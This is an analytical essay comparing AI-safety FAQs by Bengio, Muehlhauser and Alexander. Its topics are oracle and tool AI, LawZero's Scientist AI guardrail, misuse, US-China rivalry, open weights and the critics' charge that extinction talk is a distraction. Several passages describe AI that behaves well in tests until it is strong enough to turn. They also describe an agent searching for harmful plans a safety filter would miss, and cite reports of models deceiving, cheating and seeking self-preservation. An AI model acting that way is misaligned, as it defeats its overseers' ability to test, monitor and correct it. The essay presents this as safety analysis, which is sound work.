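The doubter in Bengio's FAQs never asks about tests. In 2023 Bengio mentions deception only in passing and asks for research into tools that detect an AI's hidden goals. The argument that good behaviour in tests doesn't prove an AI safe is in an essay by Sourbut that he links to. Sourbut's discussion of imperceptibility covers both gains in power and harmful ends, but Bengio's summary mentions only the gains in power. Sourbut also mentions research on "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to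 misbehave. He says that without understanding how an algorithm works, nobody can give general guarantees about it from its behaviour alone, because it might act differently in a situation the testers didn't try.

One reader noticed a similar gap in Bengio's May 2023 post, commenting that inner misalignment was "still sort of missing from the arguments". Another replied that it was part of the larger claim that nobody knows how to align AI, and that more detail would make the post less useful as an introduction. That is a fair defence of a short post, but it works less well for the FAQ. Bengio recommends evaluations and audits there, so readers need to know how an AI might pass them and still be dangerous.

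By 2025 Bengio was giving deception much more attention. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he had founded his new organisation in response to evidence of deception, cheating, lying, hacking and self-preservation in the most advanced models. The experiment in his TED talk also suggests a partial answer to Alexander, since researchers found the plan by reading the model's reasoning and didn't have to wait for it to act. Reading the reasoning helps only if it reflects what the model is actually doing, and Bengio had warned in 2023 that training might lead models to give "unfaithful explanations".

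### Machines that only answer questions

Muehlhauser treats a question-answering oracle as another superintelligence in a box. He refers to "whatever goals" its creators gave it, and he thinks it would fail for the same three reasons that boxing fails. He doesn't consider that an oracle might have no goals. Alexander's FAQ has no question about oracles.

Bengio disagrees with Muehlhauser here more sharply than anywhere else. He is "quite confident" that people could build useful and safe superhuman oracles, because such machines would have no agency, no goals and no wish to preserve themselves. Later in the same FAQ, he says that doing this reliably is still an open research problem. The two statements are consistent if he means that a method exists but nobody has found it yet, though a reader who saw only the first would think the problem nearly solved.

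His oracle would try to understand the world and answer questions with what he calls Bayesian posteriors. A posterior is the probability of an answer in the light of all the available evidence. Suppose the evidence leaves two theories about a new drug. One has a probability of 70 per cent and implies a 1 per cent risk of serious harm, and the other has a probability of 30 per cent and implies a 40 per cent risk. An oracle asked about the risk would calculate

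0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.127

and answer "about 13 per cent". What people do with the answer plays no part in the calculation, so the oracle has no reason to shade it.

According to Bengio, the danger comes from whoever uses the oracle. Someone could easily write a second program, a wrapper, that queries the oracle for how best to achieve some goal, carries out the advice, feeds back the results and repeats. The oracle still has no goals of its own, but the two programs together behave like an agent. Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT as its oracle, and Bengio thought it harmless in 2023 only because ChatGPT was not smarter than people. He therefore thinks a safe design isn't enough and also wants laws and institutions that make misuse unlikely.

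### The argument of 2012

Eleven years before Bengio's FAQ, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting this possibility. In a passage quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than he could, yet has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It shows a route, which the user can take or ignore. Karnofsky thought a much more intelligent AI could be the same kind of tool. It would predict the outcome of each possible action, score the outcomes by what the user wants, and report the best action without taking it.

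Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but becomes alarming when someone tries to express it mathematically. No machine can examine every possible action. He compared the problem to Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a given solution but finding the shortest one is very hard. Computer scientists needed about thirty years to write a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A tool that beat humanity at such problems would have to do far more than look up a route, because it would need to do original research and write its own programs.

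He also doubted that people could check the advice. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue to explain a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm unaided that the protein would fold as predicted. Rewarding the tool for plans that people understand and believe would give it a reason to influence what they believe. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that he will certainly die of it soon. It has predicted that he will kill himself on hearing this, which removes the disease at no cost.

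Yudkowsky said that tool AI might turn out to be the best approach, but that judging it would take the same specialists and much of the same research as judging an agent. He also denied that software naturally develops into advisers. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a person first would be too slow or too expensive. His view has proved a better guide to commercial AI than Karnofsky's expectation that software would make suggestions and leave people to act. In a January interview with Fortune (2026), Bengio called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible", and said that AI's ability to act by itself had grown exponentially.

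Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more precise proposal, based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. A program would compute AIXI's best plan, then print it and answer questions about it using fixed rules that pursued no goal. It would contain no code to carry out the plan. People would study the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. Karnofsky thought they would learn more from such experiments than from working out a theory of safety in advance.

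Yudkowsky objected that AIXI can only aim at patterns in its sensory input, such as a reward signal, so nobody could give it a goal in the outside world. Its internal picture of that world might also make no sense to a human. He doubted, too, that a program could explain an alien plan by fixed rules, without considering which explanations people would misunderstand. The difficulty of specifying goals is peculiar to AIXI, but the difficulty of explaining plans would affect any machine whose plans are too complicated for its users.

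Bengio's oracle avoids some of these problems because it only estimates how likely a statement is to be true, whereas Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that scores best. If the oracle answered the patient honestly, it would give his real chances, whatever he might do on hearing them. But an answer can still make itself come true. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank will probably fail, customers will withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it says the bank is sound, they will stay and the bank may survive. Either forecast could prove accurate. An oracle rewarded for being right after people have heard its forecasts would therefore gain by steering events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Its builders could avoid this by training it on records that its answers cannot affect, but it would still have to answer questions about future events that its answers could change.

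### Scientist AI and LawZero

In 2025 Bengio turned his oracle idea into a research programme called Scientist AI. He launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, on 3 June that year to develop it. By February 2026 LawZero had raised more than 35 million US dollars and employed about 30 people. It planned at that time to grow to more than 100, and had signed a letter of intent with the Canadian government for further support.

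LawZero's *Research* page compares Scientist AI to an ideal scientist who knows the laws of nature and uses them to make predictions, but doesn't care how things turn out. It is supposed to help with scientific discoveries and act as a guardrail for AI agents. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the system would block anything too risky. Bengio had mentioned in 2023 that safe AI could be used against dangerous AI, but he didn't say how the safe AI might check the dangerous one.

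An ordinary language model learns to continue text written by people, so it may write what a person would write even when it has better information. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a predictor that people could ask what it actually believes. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report everything it knows, which Bengio doesn't claim to have solved. His predictor might withhold knowledge, but it would not lie, so people could trust it whenever it expressed high confidence. This could be enough for a guardrail, which can block any action the predictor is unsure about. But the guardrail would also block many harmless actions, and companies in a hurry might switch it off.

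He also argues that a predictor is unlikely to become an agent by accident, because predictors with an agenda make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. For example, if a hidden agenda required 100 separate answers all to be wrong in a particular direction, and each had an even chance of going that way, chance alone would produce the pattern about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

But training doesn't pick a predictor at random. A single cause, such as a habit learned from text written by people with goals, could push all 100 answers in the same direction. As with Muehlhauser's tiny dot of human minds, a region's small size doesn't show that training will miss it, so Bengio needs a further argument about which predictors training tends to produce. The subgoals he thought had emerged in GPT-4 suggest that agency can arise in a system built to predict text.

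LawZero has tried to supply that further argument. Its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2 July 2026) announces a paper by a team under Bengio with a mathematical framework for a predictor that is honest and pursues no goals. According to the release, current systems are dangerous because they are trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes, which can make them goal-directed without their designers intending it. The mathematical argument is an advance on 2023, when Bengio expressed confidence without one. But it holds only if its assumptions do, and engineers would still have to show that a large system trained on real data satisfies them.

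Bengio's confidence had grown before the paper came out. He was "quite confident" in 2023 and "now very confident" in January 2026, according to Gairola (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio Declares 'I'm Now Very Confident' Humanity Can Create Honest, Transparent*. Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also fear it will arrive too late to matter, because the most capable systems are improving so quickly and cost so much to match.

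Being late would be especially damaging for a guardrail. Muehlhauser warned that any filter on a superintelligence's actions sets human design skill against a greater intelligence. Scientist AI would improve the odds because the filter would be highly intelligent too, but only if it kept up with the agents it was checking. If it mistakenly passed one harmful plan in 10,000, that might be good enough against an agent that occasionally proposed a harmful plan by accident. But an agent that searched a million harmful plans for ones the filter would pass could expect to find about a hundred.

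Even if a Scientist AI worked perfectly, someone could still build a wrapper that uses its honest predictions to choose harmful actions. Bengio told Fortune that a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has appointed a prominent board to help with decisions about such misuse. The board can decide what LawZero builds and who can use it, but it has no such control over a government or company that builds its own version from the published ideas.

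## How do they answer objections about malicious users, companies, rival states and open-source AI?

People can misuse even a well-designed AI, so Bengio also has to answer readers who trust users, companies and governments to behave well, or who think nobody can restrain them. Six of the thirteen headings in his 2024 essay address such readers. The older FAQs mention these subjects only in passing.

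In the one short passage on competition in his FAQ for MIRI, Muehlhauser says economic and military pressure might lead designers to tolerate an AI's bad motivations and rely on other ways of controlling it, until one of the risks they take goes wrong. Alexander uses his example of a careless twenty-first team to show that locking up one superintelligence isn't enough, and his example of a chief executive who tells an obedient AI to seize the world to show that obedience isn't enough. Neither author asks what laws, treaties or company boards could do.

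Some of Alexander's readers thought he was worrying about the wrong threat. One commenter on the *Superintelligence FAQ* wrote that if an AI can hack into a nuclear base and launch the missiles, a person can do it too, perhaps with an AI's help, and people have a long history of killing each other. If the attack takes more skill than any human has, a person could carry it out only with an AI's help, which is what Bengio means by misuse.

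### A few people are enough

One of Bengio's doubters asks why anyone in their right mind would tell a computer to destroy humanity. Bengio replies that people have committed genocides and started wars that killed a large part of their own side. Most people may be compassionate, but a few with violent or misguided aims can do great harm if they get a very dangerous technology. He mentions Chaos-GPT, an AI agent that somebody had jokingly told to destroy humanity. It was far too incompetent to do any damage, but Bengio asks what the same instruction might do five or ten years later.

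If one person in a million wants to cause mass death, a product with 100 million users reaches 100 of them. Most of them lack the skill or materials to do it today. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bengio explains why AI might change that. He says a technology's danger depends on how powerful it is, how autonomously it acts and how many people can use it. Nuclear weapons are powerful, but the materials are hard to get and very few people control the weapons. Anyone can download software or use an AI over the internet, generally without a licence, and can instruct an AI without knowing how to program. Synthetic biology is also becoming more accessible. Individuals can now order microbes with new DNA, and even a biologist would find it hard to judge whether these could be used as weapons.

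The risk from malicious users depends mainly on how much an AI helps someone who lacks expertise, and Bengio had no measurements of that in 2023. A company that runs a chatbot can also refuse dangerous requests and look for suspicious customers. These measures protect people as long as the company keeps control of the model.

People with no bad intentions may also take terrible risks. When the doubter says that nobody would build an AI they knew to be unsafe, Bengio answers that builders may be greedy or mistaken, citing the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and they were right, but a small group made the decision for everyone on Earth.

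### Costs that fall on other people

In 2024 Bengio responds to the objection that companies will want their AI to be safe. He argues that safety and profit sometimes conflict, as when fossil fuel companies kept selling products that heat the climate and drug companies sold thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly says the thalidomide case predates the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency already existed and kept the drug off the American market, while families in West Germany, Britain and elsewhere suffered most of the harm. The correct history supports his argument, because it shows a regulator preventing a disaster that the manufacturer failed to prevent.

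Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a company worth 500 billion dollars expects 10 billion in profit from releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing 10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 100 billion dollars, ten times the profit. Lawsuits can't correct this, because a court can't collect more than the 500 billion the company has. The company's own expected loss is therefore at most 5 billion dollars, so it gains on average by releasing the model.

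This account fits extinction less well, because the company's owners would die too. Bengio explains that case by developers' wishful thinking. When the risk is very uncertain, he says, they can easily convince themselves that they will solve the problem in time. He also doubts that legislators can keep up, because they usually close a loophole after a company has used it, and they may not get many chances to do that with a superintelligence.

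In *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects*, slides for a June conference, Bengio (2024) applied this reasoning to the companies' own safety policies. He wrote that not every company had a policy, that no regulator enforced them, and that they were vague and set no numerical thresholds. He expected that if a test revealed a dangerous capability that was hard to fix, a company would feel pressure to cheat, get around its promised pause or hide further progress.

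In the 2024 essay, Bengio proposes that governments make AI companies put independent scientists and representatives of civil society and the international community on their boards. In August, the White House was planning something much weaker, a voluntary review of advanced models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Bengio expects companies to neglect safety when it becomes expensive, and that is when a voluntary review gives the least protection.

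### The case for going faster

Other readers agree that AI will be very powerful and want it sooner because of the good it could do. Bengio replies that they must also weigh the risks. If AI might double life expectancy but might also kill everyone or end democracy, he would rather wait a little longer for a cure for cancer and use the time to make AI safe.

Whether he is right depends on how many deaths a delay would cause and how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all those deaths, a five-year delay would mean 300 million more deaths, equal to nearly 4 per cent of the people now living. Counting only people now living, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. If AI only cured cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, a cut of 0.6 points would be enough.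 Including future generations makes the case for delay far stronger. There is no case for delay, however, if careless developers ignore it and the risk stays the same.

Bengio remarks that many who call for speed would profit from it. They could still be right about the number of lives at stake, so the remark doesn't settle the question. It is more useful as a warning to governments about whose estimates of the benefits to trust.

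### Rivalry between the United States and China

Many people in the West fear that if they slow down for safety, China will gain a decisive economic and military lead. Bengio takes this seriously because he thinks democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and he worries that AGI could help autocrats stay in power or even create a world government of their own. He calls the situation a "tragic dilemma". He also points out that the Chinese government fears the United States for the same reason and speeds up its own research. But a rogue superintelligence would threaten both countries, whichever one lost control of it. He hopes leaders who see this will invest in safety and perhaps share research that makes AI safer without making it more capable.

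How far this argument goes can be worked out in a simple model. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, sharing the lead at 5, coming second at 0 and losing control of AI at −100. Suppose also that its rival holds back, and that nothing goes wrong if both do. Holding back is then worth 5. If *p* is the chance that racing ends in loss of control, racing alone is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

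At 1 per cent, racing is worth 8.9, so the government gains by cheating on its rival. At 10 per cent, racing is worth −1, so the government does better by holding back, even if nobody checks. The break-even point is about 4.5 per cent.

If the rival races anyway and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, holding back is worth −10. Joining the race, with an even chance of winning, is worth −5.5 if a second racer adds no danger, and it remains the better choice unless the second racer raises the chance of disaster above about 14 per cent. A government that accepts Bengio's argument therefore has a strong reason to want an agreement but only a weak reason to hold back alone. Bengio fears that governments will not believe him in time. They have centuries of experience with armed rivals and none with rogue AI, so they may treat rivals as a real danger and rogue AI as speculation.

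The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the talks would start by November. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their aims include preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

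These statements support Bengio's claim that the rivals share an interest in not losing control. In terms of the model above, they are some evidence that neither leader thinks the danger is zero. Nothing in these accounts limits how capable an AI either country may build, or lets either country inspect the other's laboratories.

### Treaties and chips

Bengio accepts that treaties are hard to achieve. He recommends studying the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The United States offered to give up an advantage, but the Soviet Union didn't trust the terms and rejected the plan. Bengio says a treaty on AI would need a common interest, in this case avoiding extinction, and a way for each side to verify that the other complies. He writes in his slides that cooperation "won't work without compliance verifiability". Verification is the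 harder of the two requirements because AI is mostly software, which is easy to change and hide.

Bengio proposes verifying compliance through AI chips. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Governments could require those companies to build in controls that prevent anyone from hiding the chips and allow each chip to run only code that a jointly chosen authority has approved. Inspectors could then count the chips, as they do with nuclear material.

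Bengio names two ways chip controls could fail. Researchers might find ways to train AI with far fewer chips. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every eight months, about 100 would be enough after ten halvings, or less than seven years, and a group could hide those in an ordinary office. Thieves could also copy a finished model, which costs little to run or adapt and doesn't need the best chips. He therefore wants much stronger security at the laboratories, and treats chip controls as one protection among several.

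A treaty would eventually need every country to sign, and Bengio asks why poorer countries would. He answers that it would have to stop the leading powers from using AI to dominate others and share AI's benefits worldwide. In 2023 he had already suggested giving the most powerful systems to neutral international organisations, which he compared to a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory. His doubter points out that some countries would cheat. Bengio answers that secret projects would probably have less money and fewer top scientists, which is plausible for a small group but much less so for a superpower.

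Current American policy uses the same bottleneck to slow a rival down, whereas Bengio's controls would let rivals check each other. Rediff also reports Bessent as saying that the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions may make Bengio's plan harder, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and a treaty would then have to cover factories that neither side trusts the other to monitor.

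### Regulation that comes late

By 2023 some readers thought it was already too late, and the doubter in Bengio's FAQ says that the cat is out of the bag and governments are too slow. Bengio replies that climate activists keep working even though much of the harm has begun, because they can still reduce later harm. In 2024 he concedes that researchers may already have found most of the principles needed for AGI. He argues that even lowering the probability of catastrophe would be a gain. To keep up with rapid change, he recommends laws that state general principles and leave the details to a regulator, as American law does with aviation.

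The European Union's AI Act supports both the doubter's claim that legislation is slow and Bengio's case for starting early. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 but gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only in August 2026. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were considering the bill, and they had to add rules for such models. The Act also shows that governments can still pass binding rules after a technology has spread. Whether those rules prevent any catastrophe is unknown, since the powers to enforce them are only a few months old.

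### The argument about openness in 2015

Software is open source if its developers publish the code for anyone to use and change. With AI, the important part is usually the model's parameters, or *weights*, and a model is called open-weight if its developer publishes them. None of the older FAQs discusses openness, but people in the AI safety community had argued about it at length.

When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, its founders promised to share what they developed. Co-founder Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that most people are good and together hold the bad ones in check. He expected that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, and thought this safer than a single AI far more powerful than everything else.

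Alexander replied the same month on Slate Star Codex with a parable. In the 1920s, idealists fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover how to build a bomb from the parts of a Model T car engine, though a bomb with the slightest fault will blow up half the world. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household, and within a week faulty bombs have destroyed both hemispheres.

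Alexander thought controlling a superintelligence was a harder problem than stopping a villain from misusing one, so he wasn't worried about "Dr. Evil", Levy's name for a villain with a powerful AI. He worried about carelessness, and imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace of AI development.

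Alexander granted that if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, openness would do some good by keeping any single owner from gaining too much power. He didn't think this benefit was worth the risk. He wrote that he would on the whole prefer constitutional government to Google taking over the world, but that this was nothing compared with the end of the human race. He took the danger of one person's control more seriously in his FAQ a year later.

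Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had organised a petition for openness, disagreed in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need very large computing resources, so Dr. Amoral would need more than a set of plans, and the public might notice his supercomputer. Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects. His argument works well for published research but less well for published weights, because somebody else has already paid for the training.

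Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that the safety community was itself divided, and thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. A later post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, sided with Alexander, arguing that sharing results would create more close competitors to DeepMind, some of them less committed to safety. Some people inside OpenAI also doubted the founders' promise. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted on his blog, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, says that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI could share less as AI came closer, but that openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

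### Good AIs against bad AIs

In 2023, Bengio answered Altman's old argument again when the doubter in his FAQ said that safe AIs would outnumber dangerous ones and could fight them. A year later, he described it as the belief that if everyone had an AGI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. The only person he names in reply is Hinton, who had asked how people would feel about open-source development of nuclear weapons. Alexander had made the same comparison in 2015, but Bengio doesn't mention him.

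Bengio finds two flaws in the argument that a majority of good AIs would protect us from bad ones. A well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI, because the AI may have goals the owner never intended. And a majority doesn't win if attacking is easier than defending. If the good AIs stopped 99 per cent of attacks, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping 100 in a row, and one successful attack might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

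Bengio's main example is a biological weapon. An attacker can prepare it in secret and release it all at once, and the disease spreads exponentially while the defenders look for a cure. He thinks people have seldom used such weapons mainly because the disease can infect the attacker's own side, and a vaccine may stop working when the germ mutates. An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity wouldn't face that risk. This argument is strong for loss of control but weaker for misuse, because a human attacker can still catch the disease. Even the AI would have to wait until it could run its power stations without people.

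A reader can object that Bengio assumes attackers will have future AI while defenders have only present-day medicine. If AI can design a pathogen, other AIs can detect it and help design the vaccine, and governments and large companies will have more and better AIs than any terrorist. Bengio accepted part of this in 2023, when he wrote that good AIs could help detect pathogens, protect computer networks and trace fraud. But he added that people would first need AIs they could trust and much more research on defence, and that he would not rely on this protection alone.

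Bengio is most afraid that somebody will find a better algorithm, train it on existing computers and suddenly have a system far ahead of all others. The many good AIs would then be no match for it. He wants such a system controlled by a trained committee that follows strict procedures, as with nuclear material. This danger is a good reason to guard the most advanced system, but not a reason to withhold a model that trails the leaders, because the defenders already have something better.

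If open models trail the leading models by a year, defenders have a year to prepare for what the next open model can do. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly they can put defences in place. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, though users may take much longer to install the fix. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and much of the world waited longer for doses. A year might therefore be enough to prepare for computer attacks but not for a pandemic.

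Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to reproduce the behaviour of a more advanced one, could shorten the head start. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Even a long head start would only postpone the problem if somebody eventually publishes a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

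### Publishing a model for good

Bengio says he finds it painful to ask whether sharing knowledge is always good. In 2024 he conceded that publishing AI systems might at that point help safety more than it hurt, because it let university researchers study them and the systems did not yet seem dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. He expected the balance to change as AI approached human level, and asked readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

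Bengio also gives technical reasons to treat models with published weights differently. Users can trick closed models into ignoring their safety rules, but this is much easier for attackers who have the weights. They can also train the model further and bring out abilities its developer had suppressed or never noticed. Bengio cites a study in which GPT-4 persuaded people better than other humans did when it had personal information about them, and he imagines somebody training such a model on millions of conversations until it became far more persuasive. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for everyone at once, whereas old copies of an open model stay in circulation. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the same point about loss of control, and argues that export controls can still help, but only if they are applied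 at the right chokepoints.

The best argument for openness is that if only a few companies own the most capable AI, they may become more powerful than the governments that regulate them. Unlike Alexander in 2015, Bengio shares this fear, but he doesn't think publishing model weights removes the danger. Adapting a model takes expertise, and the cost of training the next one grows so fast that few organisations can pay for it. He would let trustworthy researchers examine the closed models under controls that stop them taking the code away, and have the public represented in the companies' governance. That would give outsiders some oversight, but much less independence than having their own copy would, since no company or government could withdraw it.

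The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues for that independence. It describes open models as cheaper, more adaptable, and a safeguard against governments that interfere with access to information. It also argues that they are not inherently more dangerous and that restricting them is the greater risk "right now". Bengio's 2024 concession brings him fairly close to this view on present models. He differs on future models and on who should set the limits, which he thinks is a job for democratic governments rather than the heads of companies.

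American policy has so far favoured openness. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that the White House's voluntary review would leave out open models. Europe's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but that won't delete copies people have already downloaded.

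Competition with China makes restrictions harder to defend. The Manhattan Institute reports that developers worldwide who want an open-weight model now usually start with a Chinese one. If American companies stopped publishing models, many users would choose the Chinese ones. The institute also reports that independent testers found the Chinese models far easier to trick and hijack than American ones. Those tests are consistent with Bengio's warning, but they don't isolate the effect of openness, because the Chinese developers may also have put less work into safety.

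The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting American laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable models on a regular schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. This would answer Bengio's complaint that company heads alone decide what to release, but safety would depend heavily on the evaluations. Bengio warned in his 2024 slides that such tests are spot checks and give no idea of how many dangerous abilities they miss. If an evaluator missed one in an open model, the model could not be recalled.

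## How do they answer the charge that the warnings are a distraction or hype?

In Alexander's FAQ, the questioner says that superintelligence "sounds a lot like science fiction". Alexander answers by listing people who take it seriously, many of them from the technology industry. He reports that DeepMind made Google promise an AI ethics board when Google bought the company for $400 million, and that DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg called superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". By 2023 critics were using endorsements like Legg's as evidence against the warnings, because they suspected that people who sell AI had something to gain from saying it might kill everyone.

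Neither of the older FAQs answers this suspicion or the related charge that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. When Muehlhauser and Alexander wrote them, AI products harmed far fewer people, and no large AI company was warning of extinction. In May 2023 the heads of several such companies signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In his FAQ for MIRI, Muehlhauser says the most immediate concern may be battlefield robots, but he sets them aside because Friendly AI research deals with "a problem of a much larger scale". Later critics objected to ranking problems this way.

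The charge of distraction is older than ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo as an early version of it. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), a participant from the arts and humanities says that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

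### The critics' case

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her and summarises several other critics. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, regards the warnings as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI, and distrusts those who switch from praising AI to fearing it. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather work on known problems, such as biased training data, misinformation and the loss of privacy. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender titled a 2023 article "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype".

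In June 2023, the month of Bengio's FAQ, the editors of *Nature* made the same case. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that disputes their editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors also argued that such narratives encourage countries to race each other and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that companies can use the subject to look responsible, and politicians can use it to distract from their failure to deal with present problems.

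Mitchell's objection depends on the danger being very unlikely. She thinks it is, because she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Proving that the danger is real would answer her objection but not the editors' complaint about who gets heard, which could still be right.

### Bengio's answer on distraction

Bengio calls the objection "a very important point". At the start of the 2023 FAQ he mentions his earlier work on the social effects of AI, and names discrimination and the concentration of power in a small, unrepresentative group as harms that deserve attention. He then says people don't have to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. He points out that climate change is already causing droughts, yet nobody ignores future rises in sea level on that account.

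Bengio also thought the warnings were already helping the effort against current harms. Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak had begun to speak about governing AI, and he thought this did more for that effort than any previous attempt had. He expected current harms and catastrophic risks to need much the same oversight, audits and tests. He also described discrimination and corporate concentration as cases of misalignment, because companies and the systems they build may pursue goals that don't fit society's needs.

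That last argument stretches the meaning of "misaligned". A program that unfairly rejects insurance claims may be doing just what the insurer wants. It is then aligned with its owner, and better methods of making AI obey its owner would not help the customers. Bengio can call the program misaligned with society, but then the remedy is an insurance law, which has little to do with research on controlling superintelligence.

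The audits may also overlap less than he suggests. An auditor can look for bias in a hiring program by comparing how it treats different groups of applicants, while testing whether a model could help make a weapon requires biologists and access to the most capable systems. A law limited to the largest models would not cover the hiring program. Bengio writes elsewhere in the FAQ that existing specialised systems are "already safe (but not always fair and accurate)". A critic such as Gebru could reply that a system that wrongly denies someone a job isn't safe for that person.

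A year later, people had asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room". He answers that people in a democracy discuss many things at once, and that nobody asks climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of exploited child workers. He would understand the request if his critics could show that catastrophe was impossible. But he doesn't accept that the danger is distant, because AGI might be only a few years away and laws take longer than that. He also argues that people's future well-being and their control over their own future are human rights.

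Bengio's practical point is that the camps focused on present and future risks both want governments to regulate AI, and that many recent bills cover both kinds of risk. He therefore regards the quarrel as infighting that helps opponents of regulation. This is persuasive unless the camps want different laws, in which case legislators still have to decide which to pass first.

### Three experiments on readers

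Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The February experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the June experiment had 4,800 in the United States.

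One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

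The existential headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group; a negative number would suggest distraction.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
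| First | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
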